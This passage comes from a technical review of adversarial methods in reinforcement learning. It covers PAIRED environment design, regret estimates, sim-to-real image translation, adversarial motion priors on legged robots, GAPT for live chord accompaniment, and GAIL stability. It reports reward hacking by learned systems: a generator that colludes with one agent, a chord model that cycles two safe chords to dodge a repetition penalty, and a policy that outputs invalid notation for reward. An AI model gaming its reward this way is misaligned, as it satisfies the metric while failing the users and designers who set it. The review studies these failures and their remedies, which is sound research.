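| Long winding path | 0 (fails) | 0.46 (150 steps) | 0.46 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the policy's return gets the same reward from each of the last three mazes. PAIRED's generator gets its highest reward from the detour, the easiest maze that the policy can't yet solve. Once the policy solves the detour in 60 steps, for a return of 0.78, the gap there shrinks to 0.04 and the long path gives the generator the highest reward instead. The mazes therefore get harder as the policy improves, without a schedule set by hand.

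At equilibrium, if the generator and the antagonist together play their best reply, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues use two small examples to show how this goal differs from the alternatives. In the first, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, and each rival scores 100 in four of them and 0 in the other. Domain randomisation favours a rival because its average is higher, at 80. Minimising worst-case regret selects the policy that always scores 75, because its worst-case regret is 25, compared with 100 for a rival.

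In the second example, one policy always scores 0, and another scores 100 in one environment and −1 in the other. Maximising the worst-case return selects the first policy, because the second can score −1. Minimising the largest regret selects the second, because its regret is at most 1, while the first policy's regret can reach 100.

### PAIRED's results and a case of collusion

Dennis and colleagues trained five policies per method and gave each policy ten attempts at mazes it had not seen in training. In the two hardest mazes, both designed by hand, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Policies trained against a return-minimising generator succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never succeeded. When the test mazes differed from training only in the number of randomly placed blocks, all three methods did fairly well. Random placement rarely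 produces long corridors, which is probably why domain randomisation prepared policies poorly for real mazes.

The longest paths that agents learned to solve were about 15 steps with the original generator, but only about 2 steps with an alternative that chose the contents of each grid square in turn. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of the second kind mostly builds impossible mazes, which give none of the three learners a useful signal.

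PAIRED was also tested on Hopper, with the generator applying extra torques to the joints. As the permitted torque rose to match the robot's own strength, a return-minimising adversary drove the policy's return to zero, while PAIRED kept the task solvable. PAIRED's policies were also more robust to changes in mass and friction. The comparison does not show that PAIRED beats a carefully limited adversary, because the return-minimising adversary had no suitable limit at the end of training.

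The method failed in another robotics task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reports that the generator appeared to tell the two agents apart. It applied much stronger forces to the policy and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap that both the generator and the antagonist were trained to increase.

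This makes the regret estimate unreliable, because it requires both agents to face the same conditions. Suppose the antagonist earns 3,000 without any disturbance, and the policy earns 500 under the strongest disturbance. The estimated regret is 2,500, but if no policy could earn more than 500 under that disturbance, the true regret is zero. The generator is then making tasks impossible again, and the estimate no longer shows it.

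The researchers did not establish how the generator distinguished between the agents. The two may have begun to visit different states, which would have let the generator identify the acting agent from the state. This could not happen in the published Hopper experiment, because the generator received only the time step and both agents got the same torques. However, this makes the adversary weaker, since it can't respond to what the robot is doing.

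### Regret can only be estimated

Even without collusion, PAIRED measures regret correctly only if the antagonist plays optimally. If both agents fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues tried replacing the antagonist with the current best-performing agent in a group, but the mazes that the policies learned to solve were less complex.

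Many later methods drop the antagonist. They draw levels at random, score them, and replay those with high scores, a procedure called prioritised level replay. One common score, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) sets out, uses the best return so far on a level, $R_{\max}$, in place of the optimal return:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the policy's estimated return from observation $o_t$. If the policy has never solved a level and its value estimates there are zero, both terms are zero and so is the regret estimate, even if the true regret is 0.8. Another common score, positive value loss, measures how often and by how much returns exceed the policy's value estimates. It has a similar weakness, because the returns of a policy that always fails never exceed those estimates.

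These errors affect training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* found that the usual regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. The paper proposes an estimate based on the policy's negative advantages and gives the generator more frequent rewards. Together, these changes consistently outperformed earlier methods.

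*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also improves the estimate, by adding the error of a network that predicts the next state, on the grounds that a policy can misjudge a level because it hasn't learned how the level behaves. It favours levels where practice seems to improve performance on others. With the same number of policy updates, its average success rate on 12 unseen mazes was 22% higher, in relative terms, than that of ACCEL, a strong earlier method that makes small edits to high-scoring levels.

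### High regret with nothing left to learn

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, a generator that maximises regret can keep choosing levels on which the policy cannot improve. Suppose a corridor forks and the goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, but the policy cannot see which level it is in. An agent that knew the level would always earn 1, while a policy that has to guess can at best earn 0.5 in both, so its worst-case regret never falls below 0.5. If an ordinary maze has a regret of 0.3, which practice could reduce to zero, the generator will still keep choosing the fork, and the policy will never practise the maze.

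PAIRED's estimate has the same flaw. If the antagonist guesses four times, its best return has a 94% chance of being 1, while the policy's average stays at 0.5.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed in experiments that learning can stall in this way. Their method, ReMiDi, searches among the policies with the smallest worst-case regret for one that also does well on the remaining levels. In their tests, it kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

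Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, combine regret with novelty. They fit a statistical model to the states and actions from recent training and favour levels that lead the policy to unfamiliar states and actions. Adding this novelty score to two leading regret-based methods improved performance on unseen levels. In the example, the fork would eventually become familiar, and the method would then favour the maze.

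A third option is to replace regret with learnability. If the policy solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero for levels that the policy always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to select levels. Learnability doesn't require an estimate of the best possible return, but it doesn't solve the problem of the fork. A policy that guesses at random succeeds there half the time, so the fork gets the maximum learnability of 0.25 although there is nothing more to learn.

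### A distribution over a fixed set of levels

PAIRED's guarantee applies only if training reaches equilibrium, and nothing ensures that it does. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed the game so that they could prove convergence. Their generator doesn't build levels. It assigns a probability $y_i$ to each level in a fixed, finite set, and the game becomes

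$$\min_x\max_y\;\sum_i y_i\,s_i(x)+\alpha H(y)$$

where $x$ stands for the policy's weights, $s_i(x)$ is the policy's regret on level $i$, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the probabilities.

Without the entropy term, the best $y$ would put all the probability on the level with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the policy could make it jump to another level. With the term, the best $y_i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i/\alpha}$. For regrets of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.14, and they change smoothly as the policy improves. The objective is strongly concave in $y$, so each policy has exactly one best $y$. PAIRED lacks this property because its generator is a neural network.

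In each iteration, the policy trains on levels drawn from $y$, the algorithm scores every level in the set, and the policy and the generator each take a gradient step. The generator's steps are much larger, so it stays close to its best response while the policy changes slowly. The double loop that Zhang and colleagues used for linear systems serves the same purpose.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The number of levels, the length of an attempt and the rewards must all be finite. The policy must be a smooth function of its weights and give every action some minimum probability, and every level must also keep a minimum probability. The generator's score must be directly opposed to the policy's return, as regret is. With suitable step sizes and enough attempts per update, the algorithm then finds a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen $\epsilon$.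 The number of iterations is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}+\frac{2\ell^3}{\alpha\epsilon^4}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the starting value of the objective and its value at the optimal policy, and $\ell$ measures how sharply the gradients can change. Halving $\epsilon$ can therefore multiply the required time by up to 16.

The theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but a very different policy could still be better. The guarantee holds for some policy during the run, not necessarily the last one. It also covers only the chosen levels, though the method is meant to do well on new ones.

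In practice, Monette and colleagues depart from the proof's assumptions because the theoretical version performed worse. They train with PPO and an adaptive optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. In two of their three benchmarks, they also replace low-scoring levels with new ones during training. They often score levels by learnability, which the proof does not cover. The published settings for the XLand-Minigrid benchmark list an entropy weight of zero, which removes the property the proof depends on.

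In tests with ten runs per method, the practical method did better on two of three benchmarks than earlier methods, which were domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and a method that samples levels by learnability. It led on ordinary mazes, but its largest gain was on XLand-Minigrid, a varied set of grid-world tasks, and only when learnability was the score. On Craftax, a more complex survival game, it roughly tied with a version of the learnability baseline that used Monette and colleagues' own extended score.

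The maze results support the theory best, because true regret can be computed in mazes. On the hardest solvable mazes, the version using true regret clearly did better than every other method, including the one based on learnability. Minimising worst-case regret should produce this kind of robustness, although the tested algorithm differed from the one in the proof.

### Diffusion models and the cost compared with random levels

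In environment design, diffusion models now do what a GAN's generator might have done. A diffusion model turns random noise into a level in many small steps. Chung and colleagues' 2024 method, ADD, steers these steps towards levels with high regret. It replaces a level builder trained by reinforcement learning, like PAIRED's, rather than a GAN. According to Monette and colleagues, generative models of this kind have improved on PAIRED's results but still use its unstable type of objective.

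They also take longer to train. Cho and colleagues measured average training times in hours on the maze tasks:

| Method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| ACCEL | 12.9 | 26.6 |
| TRACED | 13.8 | not reported |
| Prioritised level replay | 14.9 | 31.8 |
| ADD (diffusion) | 22.5 | 45.1 |

TRACED solved more of the unseen mazes after 10,000 updates than any other method did after 20,000. Domain randomisation takes by far the least time per update, so comparing methods after the same number of updates puts it at a disadvantage, but TRACED's lead over it also holds for roughly equal training time. Cho and colleagues stopped TRACED early because longer trial runs of both TRACED and ACCEL began to oscillate after converging.

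Methods that choose their training levels may have an advantage in mazes. Monette and colleagues note that domain randomisation can compete with more elaborate methods in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones. Even methods that select levels by score tend to work best when some training levels are random.

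## Tests on physical robots and with live users

Of the experiments so far, only DRAGEN's grasping test used a physical robot. Physical trials expose a policy to conditions missing from the simulator, such as the lighting in a real room or the torque limit of a knee joint. But they are slow and expensive, so most are small, and some teams publish videos instead of numerical results.

### Making simulated images look real

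*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) started from a policy that grasped objects in 95% of simulated attempts but only 21% of real ones. The policy worked from camera images, and the simulator's images did not look real.

A GAN can learn to translate simulated images into realistic ones without matched pairs, because its discriminator only needs a collection of real images. But the generator may add or delete objects, because an image can look real and still show the wrong scene. CycleGAN adds a second generator that translates real images into simulated ones, and penalises both generators if an image changes after being translated and then translated back. An object can still vanish from the realistic image and reappear in the back-translation, because the first generator can encode the missing information in fine details.

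Rao and colleagues therefore also compare what the images imply for the task. Let $q$ be the estimated value of an action given the simulated image, $q'$ its value given the realistic version, and $q''$ its value after the round trip. The generators pay a penalty of

$$(q-q')^2+(q-q'')^2+(q'-q'')^2$$

and a matching one for real images. In grasping, the value is roughly the chance of success. Suppose a grasp has a value of 0.8 in the simulated image. If the translation only changes the table's colour, all three values stay at 0.8 and the penalty is zero. If it deletes the object and the second generator restores it, the values might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, for a penalty of 0.98. The round-trip penalty would be close to zero in both cases.

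In the first test, the policies trained only on simulated images, with or without GAN translation. The GANs learned from 580,000 recorded real attempts. Four robot arms then made 102 attempts each, with six unfamiliar objects per arm.

| Treatment of the simulated images | Successful real grasps |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Random changes to colours and textures | 37% |
| Ordinary GAN | 29% |
| CycleGAN | 61% |
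| GraspGAN, which also tracks the outlines of objects | 63% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from cycle consistency, and the value penalty added another 9 points. GraspGAN did slightly better than CycleGAN, but its extra component is specific to grasping.

The value penalty works for any task with a value function, but it can fail if the value networks give every image the same score, which makes the penalty misleadingly low. Rao and colleagues had to watch for this and adjust the weights.

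A second type of robot picked rubbish-like items out of bins. Its policies trained on a mixture of real and simulated attempts, and each comparison varied only whether RL-CycleGAN translated the simulated images. Translation raised the success rate from 13% to 72% with 3,000 real attempts, and from 36% to 95% with 80,000. Each test had 108 grasps, so the margin of error on the 95% figure is several percentage points, far smaller than the gains.

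The best results came from freezing the generator after adversarial training, then training a new policy from scratch on its images. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Assembly with Visual Inputs* (2022) uses CycleGAN in the other direction, translating the real camera's images into the simulator's style, and its policy inserted a real peg into a hole. This requires no changes to the simulator, but the robot has to run the generator while it works.

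### Motion recordings as a second reward

Translating images does not correct errors in the simulator's physics, which a policy can also exploit. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for moving at the commanded speed. It learned to vibrate its feet against the ground, which gave excellent speed control in the simulator but was too violent to try on the real robot.

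The usual remedy is a long list of hand-written penalties for high torque, jerky movement and so on. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, had proposed a discriminator instead. Their adversarial motion prior (AMP) was meant for animated characters, and it adds a learned style reward $r_S$ to the task reward $r_G$:

$$r=w_G\,r_G+w_S\,r_S, \qquad r_S=\max\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

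The discriminator $D$ receives two consecutive states, $s$ and $s'$, because motion recordings contain a body's movements but not the commands sent to its muscles. It learns to output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for transitions from the policy. If a transition has frequency $p$ in the recordings and $q$ in the policy's behaviour, the best output is $(p-q)/(p+q)$. For a transition that never occurs in the recordings, this output is −1 and the policy receives a reward of 0. For one that is equally common in both, the output is 0 and the reward is 0.75. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one cannot exceed 1.

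AMP also penalises the discriminator for steep changes in its output around the recorded motions, since these can make the policy overshoot them. This gradient penalty was the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws.

A simulated humanoid trained with 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running clips from eight people learned to change gait as its target speed rose. The clips had no labels, and the policy was not told which one to use. It achieved 0.90 of the maximum task return, compared with 0.46 for a policy trained with only walking clips and 0.63 for one trained with only running clips.

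AMP imitates a single clip less precisely than pose-by-pose tracking does. When Peng and colleagues gave both methods one clip at a time, tracking had the lower average error on 18 of 20 motions. On the front flip, AMP's character only shuffled forwards, to avoid falling. The researchers also acknowledge mode collapse, in which a policy given a large and varied set of clips tends to imitate only a few of them.

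### The first legged robots

Two teams applied AMP to physical robots in March 2022. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd and fitted them to the body of the A1, a small four-legged robot. The table gives their results in simulation. The cost of transport is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower value means more efficient movement.

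| Style reward | Cost at 0.4 m/s | Cost at 1.6 m/s | Actual speed when told 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| None | 14.03 | 5.18 | 1.61 |

The policy trained with AMP used 21 to 32% less energy across four speeds than the one trained with the hand-written reward, and it controlled its speed about as accurately. The policy trained without a style reward followed commands best, so the task reward alone is a poor guide to whether a policy is usable.

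On the real robot, the AMP policy followed changing commands, took sharp turns and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. Escontrela and colleagues show this mainly in pictures and curves and do not report the number of attempts or falls. They also randomised friction, mass and motor strength in training, so the successful transfer is not due to the discriminator alone.

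Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with wheels to stand up on its hind legs, drive around and sit down again. With hand-written rewards, sitting down worked well in simulation, but on the real robot the front legs hit the ground so hard that the load on the knees exceeded the safety limit.

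The team fixed this by recording the policy standing up, reversing the recording and giving it to a discriminator as an example of how to sit down. The robot then lowered its body before tipping forward, which softened the impact. The team discovered the problem only in a physical trial, although the fix came from simulated data.

The task and style rewards could also conflict. A reward for keeping the body level made the policy sit down faster and lose the gentle motion, so Vollenweider and colleagues switched off the task reward for a set time after each command to sit. They used a separate discriminator for each style, and found that training the discriminators too fast or too slowly relative to the policy made the policy's style worse. As with the A1, the hardware results are demonstrations, with no success rates reported.

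### Humanoids with and without a discriminator

AMP is still widely used on humanoid robots, but since 2025 several teams have replaced it. In *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: training easily gets stuck when the discriminator learns badly, and a single score doesn't identify which joint the policy should correct.

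Their alternative trains a generator on human motion before reinforcement learning begins, then freezes it. The generator predicts the next pose from the current reference pose and the commanded speed, and the policy earns a reward for matching that pose's joint angles and the positions of key points on the body. They report more natural movement than earlier methods, both in simulation and on a real humanoid.

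Freezing the generator is less risky here than freezing a discriminator, because the generator supplies a target, and the reward falls when the policy moves away from that target, however strange the new motion is. The target can still be wrong if the generator's predictions are wrong. *RuN* (2025) adds that the policy still has to imitate, keep its balance and carry out its task at the same time.

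Another replacement is a frozen diffusion model that scores motions. According to *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), the model learns to identify noise mixed into human motions. During policy training, the method adds noise to the policy's motion and gives a higher reward the better the model identifies that noise. One model can serve many tasks, whereas Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. But like any frozen reward, the model may be open to reward hacking.

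*PFM-HR* (2026) criticizes this scoring for needing repeated runs of a large model and recordings in their original order. It instead trains a model on single poses, in any order, and then freezes it.

*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) argues that AMP's reward can give the policy little guidance while its motions are still very different from the recordings. Its proposed reward instead depends on how far the policy's motions are from the recorded ones. This reward model still has to adapt as the policy changes, so the moving-target problem remains.

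The RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics ran the most extensive hardware tests without a discriminator. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) rejected adversarial training because it is sensitive to reward scale and discriminator design and gives only indirect control over the resulting motion. In their method, a teacher policy first learns to follow complete human movements from about three hours of recordings. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the robot's own sensors and a commanded speed and direction.

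The student responds poorly to commands that aren't in the recordings, so a second stage trains it on arbitrary commands. This stage could easily make the policy drift away from the human gait. To prevent this, some of the simulated robots keep training to follow the recordings, which serves the same purpose as AMP's style reward but doesn't require training a second network.

The resulting policies ran on three humanoids, including outdoors. On Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1, the steady-state speed error was 0.06 metres per second at a commanded speed of 1.2, compared with 0.03 in simulation. At 2.0, it was 0.20, compared with 0.13 in simulation. The robustness tests, with pushes of up to 1,400 newtons for 0.2 seconds, took place only in simulation. The study shows that humanlike walking doesn't require a discriminator, but it doesn't show that HuMBLE works better than AMP, because the main benchmark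 was a policy trained without human data.

Teams that keep AMP mostly change what the discriminator receives. In *ADP* (2026), the discriminator scores longer stretches of the body's dynamics instead of two consecutive states. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains one discriminator on getting up after a fall and another on walking and running. The second also receives the commanded speed, so a slow walk doesn't lose reward for differing from a run. *DAMP* (2026) keeps the gradient penalty for stability and shifts the balance between task and style during training. The robots, recordings and tasks differ so much between these papers that it is hard to tell whether a frozen model or an improved discriminator works better.

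*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) also cites AMP's mode collapse and instability. It relies on random disturbances for robustness instead of an adversary. At the start of each episode, it randomly draws the weights of a small neural network, which disturbs the joint torques according to the robot's state. The disturbance rule stays the same throughout the episode, as it would with a real modelling error. TOCABI, a full-sized humanoid, walked on rough terrain using the policies.

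### Chords for a live melody

People are harder to simulate than terrain because they react to what a policy does. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. At each sixteenth note, the policy chooses a chord based on the melody and chords so far, without knowing the next note.

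The policy first learned to predict the chords in existing songs. Errors compound after such training because these songs rarely contain wrong notes or show how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning lets the policy practise recovering, but it needs a reward. An earlier system, ReaLchords, took its reward from models trained to tell matching melodies and chords from random pairings.

The model hacked this reward by playing a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. A rule already penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoided the penalty. One musician later complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

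Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{coh}}+R_{\text{rules}}+R_{\text{adv}}, \qquad R_{\text{adv}}=-\log(1-D(y))$$

where $R_{\text{coh}}$ measures how well the chords fit the melody, $R_{\text{rules}}$ contains the penalties for repetition, long silences, stopping early and invalid output, and $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that the chord sequence $y$ comes from a real song. Endless repetition is easy to detect, so it lowers $R_{\text{adv}}$. A realistic sequence that ignores the melody loses $R_{\text{coh}}$ instead.

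The discriminator receives only the chords. When Wu and colleagues also gave it the melody, the policy's chords became less varied and fitted the melody less well. They suspect that the discriminator had begun to memorise particular songs.

### When the discriminator updates

GAPT limits how often the discriminator updates to keep it from becoming too strong for the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updates once every five policy updates. After that, it updates only if the average of $R_{\text{adv}}$ over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0.

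If all sequences had the same score, this threshold would correspond to $D=0.63$. The policy therefore has to fool the discriminator fairly well before the discriminator's training resumes, and an output of $D=0.5$ is not enough. VARL has a similar rule based on the discriminator's accuracy.

In the main run, GAPT's discriminator updated 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates. It is therefore frozen most of the time, but it can still update when the policy learns to earn high scores.

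### Harmony and variety in simulation

Wu and colleagues measured harmony by taking the time steps that have a melody note and calculating the share in which that note belongs to the current chord. For example, a C counts over a C major chord, but a C sharp does not. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains. They turned each sequence into a vector, computed the similarity of every pair, and summarised the resulting matrix by the entropy of its eigenvalues. Three identical sequences score 1, three entirely dissimilar ones score 3, and two identical sequences with an entirely different third score about 1.9.

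Neither measure is enough by itself, since repetition can raise harmony and random chords can raise variety. The table shows both measures for melodies from the test set and from Wikifonia, a collection the chord policies were not trained on.

| System | Harmony, test set | Variety, test set | Harmony, Wikifonia | Variety, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
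| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought variety close to the level of the original songs without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, variety on the test set averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it (standard deviations 1.5 and 1.1). The gain in harmony, from 0.477 to 0.497, is less certain because GAPT's runs varied by 0.017. All systems remain well below the original songs in harmony, but a songwriter can see the whole melody when choosing chords.

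The effect does not depend on the training algorithm. With a variant of GRPO in place of PPO, the discriminator raised variety from 16.9 to 26.6. The discriminator also worked where a KL penalty alone had not, since both versions had the same penalty. That penalty was weak, however, with $\beta=0.001$, and Wu and colleagues do not report testing stronger ones.

Two further experiments show the discriminator's limits. Doubling its weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and slightly reduced variety. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules but kept the discriminator, the policy learned to earn rewards with sequences that were not valid chord notation. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output stopped this reward hacking, which the discriminator alone had not prevented.

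Fixed melodies don't respond to the chords, so the team also trained a second policy to play melodies that do. With this simulated partner, the supervised model did best, with a harmony of 0.650 and a variety of 18.1, compared with 0.648 and 12.9 for GAPT. Wu and colleagues explain that the partner had learned to accommodate the chords it heard, which kept the music close to ordinary songs, so the supervised model rarely had to recover from a mistake. With human players, the supervised model's harmony fell to 0.448, below GAPT's 0.467, so a test with only the simulated partner would have favoured the model that harmonised less well with people.

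### Twelve musicians

In the live study, 12 experienced musicians played a keyboard with three systems, in varying order and without knowing which was which. With each system, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while looking at the upcoming chords. Each task lasted one or two minutes, so each musician played with each system for at most about six minutes, not counting a short practice. The software planned chords four beats ahead, or three seconds at the study's tempo, to allow for network delays. The simple simulations leave out this delay.

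The musicians then rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the harmony matched their melody, that the system adapted quickly, and that they felt in control. GAPT had the highest average on all three. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control, but not for harmony. This fits the recordings, in which the two systems scored almost the same on harmony (0.467 for GAPT and 0.462 for ReaLchords) but GAPT scored higher on variety (11.8 against 9.8). GAPT's more varied chords may have made it seem more responsive, even though they fitted the melody only about as well.

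A study like this with only 12 people can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the lack of a significant effect on harmony is weak evidence that no effect exists. The significant results also call for some caution, because the paper reports several comparisons at the 5% level and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The participants played for only a few minutes, so the study can't show whether musicians would still enjoy the system after a month.

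A more serious problem is that GAPT and ReaLchords differ in more than the discriminator. ReaLchords was trained on one collection of songs and GAPT on three, and GAPT also had a small bonus for randomness. Testing GAPT without the discriminator would have separated these effects, but the musicians never played with that version, so the evidence for the discriminator's own contribution comes from the simulations. There, GAPT without the discriminator was no more varied than ReaLchords, which suggests that the extra songs and the randomness bonus did little for variety. It is unknown whether they helped the musicians feel in control.

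## Experiments on training failures and remedies

Experiments with robots and musicians use only policies that trained successfully. To study failed training runs, researchers use simulation, where they can repeat training with many random seeds and change one component at a time. Such experiments can show that a remedy makes a failure rarer on particular tasks. They can't prove that training will converge, and the earlier counterexamples show that it doesn't always.

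### Returns that oscillate

A GAIL policy may reach the expert's return and then fall below it. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) treated training as a control problem, in which the policy and the discriminator should settle at a target state where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Luo and colleagues proved that GAIL can't settle at this target if its objective includes the usual entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. At the target, every action earns the same discriminator reward, so only the bonus affects the policy, making it more random. In the earlier example with two actions, the demonstrators chose A 80% of the time. With a fully retrained discriminator and a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy, the policy settles at about 76%. They keep the bonus because it aids exploration and prevents overfitting.

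Their full solution adds a correcting term to each player's update. In a simplified setting with trajectories of one step, they proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the target. However, the policy's term requires the expert's action probabilities, which an imitator doesn't have. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore changes only the discriminator, by subtracting a penalty from its objective:

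$$\frac{k}{2}\Big(D(s,a)-\frac12\Big)^2$$

where $k$ sets the strength. This version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step.

The penalty weakens the reward signal, so the policy takes smaller steps and is less likely to overshoot. In the example, when the policy chooses A half the time, the optimal discriminator rewards A by 0.62 more than B. With $k=10$ the difference is only 0.19. But the weaker signal also does less to offset the randomness bonus, so the policy settles at choosing A about 69% of the time instead of 76%.

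In practice, steadier training seems to matter more than this bias. Luo and colleagues added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL that reuses stored experience, and trained it with four demonstrations and five seeds per task. The last column shows how many updates it took to reach 95% of the maximum return, without and with the penalty.

| Body | GAIL-DAC | With the penalty | Updates (millions) |
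|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 / 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 / 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 / 0.34 |
| Walker2d | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 / 0.41 |

The clearest gain was in consistency between runs. Swings in return during training shrank by a factor of more than three on Walker2d and about ten on Ant. The policies also visited states closer to the expert's on all five bodies.

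The penalty raised the original GAIL's average score in four of five Atari games, with ten runs each. The average rose from 13,943 to 23,913 in Hero, where the expert scored 27,814, and fell from 1,474 to 1,389 in Seaquest. The change in Pong was small compared with the spread between runs.

With DiffAIL, a version of GAIL based on diffusion models, the penalty lowered the return from 5,362 to 4,837 on HalfCheetah and from 5,143 to 4,207 on Ant. The expert's returns were 4,463 and 4,228, so the policies had been outperforming the expert and now imitated it more closely. This is a loss only if the trainer wants the highest return rather than faithful imitation. The penalty takes almost no computation. In tests with the original GAIL, values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 all reduced the oscillation.

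### A reward that changes too sharply

The original GAIL collects fresh attempts for every update. Off-policy versions such as GAIL-DAC store past attempts and train a value network on them, which greatly reduces the interaction they need but makes them more prone to instability. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) examined which stabilising techniques these versions depend on in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They concluded that the method learns only if something limits how sharply the discriminator's reward can change. Of the options they compared, a gradient penalty like AMP's worked best and leaving the discriminator unconstrained worked worst.

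Suppose the discriminator's score jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when a joint command changes by 0.01. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ then jumps from 0.05 to 3.00, and the value network has to fit this jump. If the next discriminator update shifts the jump by 0.01, the reward for the commands in between changes by almost 3, and the network's estimates for them are suddenly wrong. Blondé and colleagues also proved that when the reward, the dynamics and the policy all change gradually, the action values have bounded variation too. Without a bound on the reward, variations can build up over a trajectory until the values change very sharply.

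A later study by other researchers, which trained more than 500,000 agents, raises doubt about whether explicit limits on the discriminator's sharpness are necessary. Blondé and colleagues report that such limits were always among the top performers in that study, but that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well. They reply that these regularisers also smooth the discriminator, only less directly. Dropout at a rate of 0.5, for example, halves the maximum steepness of each layer, and so cuts that of a three-layer network by a factor of eight. Some regularisation therefore seems essential, though it need not be a gradient penalty.

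### A discriminator that wins on irrelevant features

A discriminator can separate two sources perfectly without learning anything about behaviour. Suppose a person steers a robot arm in a lit room, and the policy later practises with the lamp off. Brightness alone identifies every image, so the optimal discriminator gives every policy image a score of 0. The policy can't change the lighting, so its reward stays at zero whatever the arm does, and it can't improve. VARL's discriminator also relied on a poor clue, story length, but the policy could change the length of its stories, so training swung back and forth instead of stalling.

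The warning sign of an overly strong discriminator is nearly perfect accuracy with a reward that stays flat. Blondé and colleagues list remedies from earlier work, including smaller networks, noisy labels, a limit on the information that passes through the network, and data augmentation. Most of these weaken the discriminator in general, so it might lose useful clues along with irrelevant ones.

A gradient penalty might not help, because lit and dark images differ so much that even a gently sloping function can separate them. GAPT's rule for pausing the discriminator would also help little, since brightness is easy to learn. Randomly brightening images from both sources would keep the discriminator from using brightness to tell them apart, but the designer must first notice that the lamp is the problem.

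### Why disturbances compound

Training can also fail when the adversary is too strong for the policy to learn from. Limiting the adversary's strength is harder in control than in image classification, where a wrong label does not affect the next image. Disturbing a robot changes which states it reaches next, so the effects accumulate.

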